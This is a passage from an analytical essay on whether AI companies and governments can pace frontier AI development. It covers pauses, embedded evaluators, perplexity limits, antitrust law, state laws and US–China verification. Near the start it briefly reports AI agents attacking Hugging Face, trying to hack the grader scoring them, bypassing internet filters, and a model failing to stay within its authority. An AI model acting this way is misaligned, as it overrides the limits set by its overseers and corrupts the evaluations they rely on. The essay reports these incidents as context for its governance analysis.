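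| OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | A release planned for October | That the model was not on sale |
| Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators | Faster progress in AI, and the attack by OpenAI's agents | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets | Whatever the evaluators could see and publish |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | A wish for better security and alignment, but no incident | At least six weeks | Little beyond its own statements |

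In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that the agents also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. In August, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reports disagree about the cause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to an agent that bypassed a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Later that month Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported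 that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authority.

These decisions contradict the simplest version of step 2, in which no company ever stops while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence that a company will accept losses for everybody's sake, because OpenAI's own systems had misbehaved and a worse attack could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. Stopping may have been the best choice even for a company that cared only about itself. Such risks to the company itself discourage haste without any agreement, but they may not be enough when an accident would mainly hurt other people.

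The September pause may not have delayed OpenAI much. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz lists GPT-6.2 and a more advanced internal model among the models OpenAI published measurements for in November. OpenAI may have done much of the training before it paused.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting a team of embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices and would report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the same day that "we will do the same", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

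Step 2 assumes that one company's restraint doesn't change its rivals' behavior, but here it did. Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top" and says it is common. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His evidence is anecdotal, and a policy on evaluators is easier to copy than a delay. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to "the top".

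Evaluators matter for step 3 because they could confirm to a company's rivals that it is keeping a promise to slow down, which nobody can check from outside. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies were not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they had intellectual property to protect from rivals.

#### The delay to pretraining

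Anthropic's delay is a better test of whether a company will slow down when its own systems have not just caused an accident. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, and would wait longer if he was not satisfied with security by then. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, so the company would recover some of the lost time.

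Tech Trenches doubts that the delay amounts to much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share sale documents on 26 October. It released two new models on 9 November, so customers noticed no interruption. Its share price rose about 7% on the morning of the news, although an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy.

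The share documents are a better reason to believe Anthropic than the essay is, because a company can be sued for misleading investors. Anthropic's motives are harder to separate, because part of the delay was for protecting the model's weights from theft, which a company with no interest in public safety would also want. Still, if Anthropic led its American rivals by three months, which would fit Amodei's estimate, a six-week delay would have used up nearly half of that lead.

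Amodei also claimed a larger sacrifice in October, when he wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his account is right, the company began the delay in the same month that it withdrew its promise to pause. The two decisions are compatible, because the promise was about development and the delay was about release. They suggest that a company can behave better than its formal commitments require. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, and it can infer little about that from a voluntary delay.

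Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would determine this. Without a stated test, the promise is even harder to check than the one Anthropic withdrew.

### Measuring pace in days or in perplexity

In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed evaluators at every frontier company, then common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

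The law he proposed in November would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development in general. According to UA.News, he thinks only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a legal speed limit that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic seems willing to wait four to six times as long if its rivals must wait too.

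An inspector could check how long a waiting period lasted, but would find it harder to check what people did with the model during that time. Tech Trenches objects that safety research and capabilities research overlap, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as which.

OpenAI prefers to measure how capable the models have become. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposed "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, together with other tests.

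Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, log-perplexity is the average of −log p over the whole passage. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of zero.

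*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If the scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

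A limit based on perplexity covers progress in pretraining whether it comes from more computing power, better methods or AI researchers. But Pachocki admits that the measure has serious weaknesses. Companies use different test data, the score does not correspond to any useful task, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also does not capture improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

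Verification would also be difficult. OpenAI took its measurements on its own internal code, which its rivals cannot see. A common test would need text that no company had trained on, and probably an independent body to run it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI added that the first threshold should depend on monitorability, or how well people can monitor what a model is doing. Altman called the limit on superintelligence "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

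A law could combine a waiting period with a threshold based on what a model can do. A waiting period slows every company by a known amount but is the same for harmless and dangerous models. If the law used only a threshold, companies might race until they reached it.

OpenAI did give up some secrecy when it published its scores, because they show competitors where it stands. Secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so publishing scores should help if other companies do the same. In the November statement, OpenAI also complains that it makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", as we would expect from a company in an assurance game.

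### Whether the rules would suit the companies

Many people suspect that AI companies ask for regulation because it would help them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagree about the technology. Albergotti is probably right that they are sincere, but a sincere company can still propose rules that suit it.

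Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says but argues that all the proposals in his September essay would benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require rivals to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the essay.

Karpf also expects the evaluators to fail. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf predicts that an AI evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company, and that one who earns as much as they do will depend on the company's funders. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen.

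This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, and Amodei partly answers it in his November essay. He now wants a law requiring evaluators and a regulator that could block the release of a dangerous model. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Under his proposal, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complied with the federal law could still be liable for harm it caused. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a weak federal law that shielded it from state laws and lawsuits.

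The effect of a speed limit is harder to predict. It would restrict the leading companies most, because their models are good enough to help build their successors. But a delay that applies to everyone also tends to keep companies in their current order, which benefits the leaders. Even if Karpf is right about the benefits to Anthropic, that would not strengthen the competition objection, because a leading company that benefits from a rule has a reason to support it.

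### The antitrust obstacle

Unlike the biologists who agreed to wait in 1974, AI companies have subscribers who could sue them over such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits any contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, including most agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

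A coordinated pause looks very much like a restriction of output. Felstead examines a 2023 scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every company developing similar models pauses its work until the companies have met certain safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause.

| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk |
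|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract to pause when any of them fails a test | High, because a court might find it illegal whatever its purpose |
| Mutual auditor | Each company signs separately with the same auditor, who notifies all of them of a failure | Uncertain, but lower if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective |
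| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None |

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs, who want to represent subscribers across the country, claim the four companies made an illegal agreement, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the essay. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs cite the employees' July statement as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier.

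The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to ETV Bharat, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. They object to private agreements, and they may struggle to prove that one exists. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination between rivals as a breach of Section 1. Altman's post said that he agreed with Amodei about pacing, but the specific practice he promised to copy was the use of evaluators, which does not restrict anyone's output. A detailed pact on waiting periods or perplexity would be much easier to attack. Even if the case fails, the possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies from cooperating.

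Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before they began, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and think the companies can hold safety talks without one.

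Altman, Hanley and Rao seem to be right about some kinds of cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and six large companies already share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Amodei has a better case on agreements about pace. Even a waiver from a government agency might not protect such agreements, because businesses and individuals bring most American antitrust suits and would not necessarily be bound by an agency's promise. The White House Accord that the companies signed on 29 September is voluntary, so it does not give them the protection of a legal requirement either. Companies that want to slow down together will probably need Congress to permit or order it.

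## Whether rivalry between states prevents AI law

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, and state law has bound them since January. This should not happen if step 4 of the competition objection is right that a government with an AI industry will refuse to impose strict rules on it or will soon drop them.

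### Laws that already bind developers

| Law | What developers must do | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Document the model, summarise its training data and respect copyright. For the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | The European Commission can demand information, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |
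| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
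| China's rules on generative AI (since August 2023) | Pass a security assessment and register before offering many public services, keep out banned political content, label AI-generated material | Regulators can withhold registration or suspend a service |

Illinois has focused on specific uses of AI. It bans companies from offering AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

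So step 4 is false if it means that no government will bind its own developers. It may still be true of stricter rules. Most of these laws require companies to plan, test and disclose, and none limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may improve it.

The EU's law is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the frontier companies it affects are American. Some governments hesitated when European companies were at stake. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried unsuccessfully to replace the duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to protect start-ups such as France's Mistral.

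China is harder to reconcile with the objection. Its companies are trying to catch up with American ones, yet officials check many chatbots before the public can use them. The main purpose of these checks is political control, and the rules exempt research that has not reached the public. The checks are evidence that a government in a race will accept some delay for something it cares about, but not that it would slow the research itself.

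The EU and California differ more in their fines than in the duties they impose. California's strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of these. A company with revenue of $50 billion could owe the EU $1.5 billion. American companies that obey SB 53 are therefore probably more worried about lawsuits and their reputations than about the fine.

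### Where governments cited competition

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). They were explicitly using step 4 as a reason to weaken the law, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a spending bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

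The White House then tried to override state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three attempts. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor an agency has the power to override state laws.

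President Trump's statements of September 2026 are the clearest recent case of a government citing a rival as a reason not to slow AI development. He called the demands for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, The New Indian Express reports. In November he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. That objection is to the cost of regulation and would apply even if China had no AI industry.

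Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 is only partly an example of competition preventing AI law. The California bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about curtailing innovation. His main stated objection, however, was that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size, regardless of how people would use them. A year later he signed SB 53, an AI law without the shutdown requirement. Competition may partly explain why California's law is mild, but it did not prevent the state from passing one.

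The EU's delays are also mixed evidence. Its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products it already regulates. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but it also presented the delay as part of a campaign to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive. The main duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

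#### Where competition is only an inference

Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The administration probably had China in mind, given its other statements, but the quoted parts of the letter do not mention competition. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, has since defeated a sitting state senator and told the panel that Keith covered that he would bring the bill back.

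Colorado's motive also has to be inferred. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version based mainly on notices to consumers, which EPIC says removed important safety and testing requirements. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued, and Colorado replaced the law before a court ruled. Fear of an expensive lawsuit explains this at least as well as fear that companies would move to Texas.

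Regulatory competition seems weaker than step 4 suggests, since state legislatures are not trying to outdo one another in leniency. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the association had asked him to veto it. The strongest pressure to weaken state laws has come from the federal government.

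### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that a country that abandons safety rules to win the AI race makes itself less secure. He calls this trade-off the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it in the rhetoric of governments and companies. In 2025, for example, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri accepts that the rivalry raises real security problems, but he thinks deregulation would solve them only if three assumptions were true.

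One assumption is that a technological lead will last. Abiri replies that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on another model's answers, KPBS reports. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. If it is true, it supports Abiri's argument, because faster progress in American laboratories also speeds up Chinese ones. But a small gap in test scores does not make a lead worthless, since a few months might matter a great deal if the leader's AI had begun to build its own successors.

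Another assumption is that regulation slows companies down. Abiri argues that good rules often help them, because investors like clear liability, and he credits environmental standards with creating the car makers Tesla and BYD. The claim about Tesla and BYD seems too strong, since both also needed better batteries and a lot of capital. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, and one of the reviews found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. This is a good reason to doubt that a country will lose its lead if its companies publish safety plans. It is weak evidence about a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which would slow companies down by design.

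Contrary to the remaining assumption, Abiri thinks that speed without safeguards makes a country less safe over every period he considers. In the near term, deregulation would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier. After that, AI could help modestly equipped groups make biological weapons. In the long term, countries would rush to deploy AGI they could not control.

If Abiri is right about all three, deregulation would harm the country that chose it whatever its rivals did. Each country should then regulate for its own sake, and no prisoner's dilemma would stand in the way, which is a stronger conclusion than his title suggests. He thinks the case for deregulation persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories. His argument seems right for dangers that a country's own rules can reduce, such as a terrorist's use of an American model. It is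 less convincing for loss of control. A Chinese accident could hurt Americans however strict American law was, so countries do need to act together on that danger.

### The case for putting the lead first

Some people accept most of these dangers but would still choose weak rules over a Chinese lead. Amodei wrote in September that such a lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that if China got ahead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express.

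They argue in part that Congress can tighten a weak law later, but the United States might never recover from a Chinese lead if China used it for surveillance, cyberattacks or military coercion. If step 2 is right, American restraint might not even make AI safer. Bessent also sees American models as the best defence against Chinese models, which he blames for any AI-based attack. He is wrong to blame Chinese models for every attack, because OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

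The strength of this argument depends on how much of the lead a law would give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law lowers the chance of an American AI disaster by 3 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 10. The law is worth having only if the disaster would be more than 3.3 times as bad as the Chinese lead. If a milder law lowers the chance of disaster by 1 point and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by only 0.1 points, it is worth having as long as the disaster would be more than a tenth as bad as the Chinese lead.

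The argument is therefore strong against a long pause by the United States alone but weak against the laws now in force. None of its supporters quoted here shows that SB 53 has reduced any American company's lead. Amodei fears a Chinese lead but still wants a federal law much stricter than California's.

### What one state could check about another

An agreement between the United States and China would remove most of this dilemma if each could verify that the other was complying. How much they could verify would depend on what the agreement limited.

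| What an agreement might limit | What a rival could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Production and exports, because few companies make them | Smuggled chips, and chips that a company rents abroad over the internet |
| Data centres | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, by satellite | What the chips inside are computing |
| Large training runs | Records of how operators used their chips, if inspectors could get in | Runs below the limit, or split between several sites |
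| The rate at which AI improves AI | Almost nothing from outside | Research that AI agents do in an ordinary data centre |

Chips are the most promising target for governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them compare advanced chips with the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb. Like those materials, the chips are physical, scarce and hard to make.

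Large training runs are also hard to hide completely, as a rough calculation shows. Utah's bill and a leading bill in Congress both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A good AI chip from 2024 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips working for 90 days. They would use tens of megawatts of electricity, so a government would probably know the site existed.

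It is much harder to be sure that no such run is happening. By May 2026, US officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the chips were about as fast as the one above, fewer than 4% of them would be enough for the run, so an inspector who lost track of 4% of a country's chips could miss it.

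America's own chip controls have leaked in this way. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. In November the Commerce Department had to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, now plans to make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are. This would help against smuggling, but a chip's location does not reveal who is using it or for what.

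The rate at which AI improves AI is harder still to verify. Amodei's plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, and the third is a speed limit on AI self-improvement. He cites the American and Soviet missile talks of the 1970s as a model for the speed limit. In his New Indian Express column, Aditya Sinha replies that satellites could count missiles, whereas the speed limit needs "a speedometer nobody has built". He points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

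#### The treaty of 1963

Sinha prefers the comparison with the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance. Seismometers could detect many of them but could not always distinguish a small test from an earthquake. Inspectors would have had to visit the site to settle doubtful cases, and the two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow.

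The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a good precedent for starting with limits on activities that each side can observe. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout without requiring much trust. But the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more tests underground than they had conducted in total before the treaty, and the arms race continued. An AI treaty limited to very large training runs might similarly lead developers to put more effort into smaller runs and better algorithms. A total ban without inspections carries a different risk, since the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in violation of such a ban.

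Inspection also carries a risk that the test ban avoided, because an inspector who could confirm what a training run was for might also learn how to copy it. Hatz describes a similar problem in Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, where sharing complex safety technology took a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

Step 3 of the objection seems right at present for this part of the problem. Two governments could probably monitor most chips and large data centres if both wanted to. But they could not now verify a limit on self-improvement without inspectors inside each other's laboratories, which neither has offered.

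### Washington and Beijing

China's first response to pacing was hostile. The phrase "Cold War playbook", which Alberto attributed to Xi Jinping, came from an editorial in the state-run Global Times, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial treated Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. A foreign ministry spokesman was milder, criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and saying that all parties should work together on AI. Neither statement amounts to a refusal by Xi to discuss restraint.

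Nuclear history suggests that the terms of a proposal affected whether rival states accepted it. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, countries would have handed control of dangerous nuclear work to an international body. In one account that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. A proposal to slow AI development while the United States keeps the best chips looks more like the Baruch Plan than the treaty.

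Trump and Xi still agreed at a summit in late September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's new term for AI. It was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing called it an "important pathway". According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, its aims are for the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. None of these aims requires either country to slow down.

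Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

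Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who says that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. If speed wins battles, a commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. Each side would then be tempted to cheat. The two leaders seem to have chosen a promise that is easy to make but very hard to check, because satellites can't show whether a person approved an attack.

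The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Trump told the leaders gathered there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The talks are still evidence that the two governments can discuss restraint, although they do not amount to an arms control agreement. The incident channel would be useful even if neither side trusted the other.

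### The White House Accord

Trump's domestic policy has also relied on promises. On 29 September he and the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking, create internal teams to check that the controls work, and hire external auditors. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which makes them a norm in the sense used earlier.

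The Accord now has some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may learn little about what the auditor finds. The announcement mentions no penalty for missing a deadline.

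Foreign competition is only one reason the rules are voluntary. Sinha writes that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator because they thought it would entrench the three leading laboratories. If this account is right, rivalry between American companies blocked a rule that would have applied to all of them.

The administration may go further. Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, is considering mandatory incident reports and wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His recommendations are due in early February.

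Congress may not wait for Trump. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The original would have barred states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The new version would let stricter state laws stand and would require audits of AI self-improvement. These audits could give American officials their first independent measurements of self-improvement, which a rival cannot see from outside. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes there, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A law will therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

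## When scientific communities accept binding norms, and whether AI qualifies

Anyone who cites Asilomar in favour of an AI law assumes that AI resembles recombinant DNA in the ways that matter. Several authors have tried to identify those ways, some by asking why biologists restrained themselves in a particular case and others by starting from the incentives of AI companies.

Rahul Matthan starts from mirror organisms. In Mint, he argues that researchers' restraint held because of five conditions:

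1. The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable.
2. No commercial capital had gone into the dangerous capability.
3. The community was small enough to coordinate.
4. No state had staked its competitive position on getting there first.
5. The pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

Matthan suggests that some scientists might still be trying to make a mirror organism if any of the five conditions had been missing. Yet he also says mirror-life researchers are following the biologists of the 1970s, who did not meet the first condition, since the Asilomar recommendations assumed that laboratories could contain most of the new organisms. So a field does not have to agree that the harm would be uncontainable, though it may have to agree that the work could be dangerous.

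The fifth condition nearly restates the result, because once a field's leaders have abandoned the work, the norm has mostly succeeded. To predict anything from this condition, we would need to know beforehand which leaders would be willing to stop, perhaps from how much they stood to lose.

### Incentives for companies to cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make it more likely that competing companies will all accept the cost of developing AI responsibly. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

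The table below applies their factors to the assurance game between two firms. Each firm gets 3 if both pace and −2 if both race. If only one paces, it gets −3 and the racer gets 2. With these payoffs, a firm should pace if it is at least 50% confident that its rival will.

| Factor | Meaning | Example of a change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | A firm is more confident that its rival will cooperate | The rival reveals more about its plans | Still 50%, but the firm is more likely to have it |
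| Shared upside | Both gain more if both cooperate | 3 becomes 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | A firm loses less by cooperating alone | −3 becomes −2.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | A firm gains less by exploiting its rival | 2 becomes 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Both lose more if neither cooperates | −2 becomes −2.5 | 33% |

Modest changes in the payoffs can therefore considerably reduce the need for trust. Trust does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, and it can backfire in a game of chicken, because a firm that expects its rival to hold back does best to race.

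These factors explain why some of Matthan's conditions might matter. Cheating gains little in a field with no investors and no government pressing for quick results, and people in a small field can more easily learn whom to trust. But a large commercial industry can also have the right incentives. Askell and colleagues observe that drug companies value speed too, yet a race to the bottom on safety is not widespread among them. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make selling unsafe products expensive.

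They also compare two American self-regulation schemes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, is generally considered more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They suggest this may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. Both industries are commercial, so commercial interests do not explain the difference.

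The analysis has limits, some of which are acknowledged in the paper. Its scenarios are deliberately pessimistic, with at least a moderate advantage for being first. It also treats cooperation as all or nothing, although a company can do some safety work and skip the rest, or neglect safety without meaning to.

### Grace's study of Asilomar

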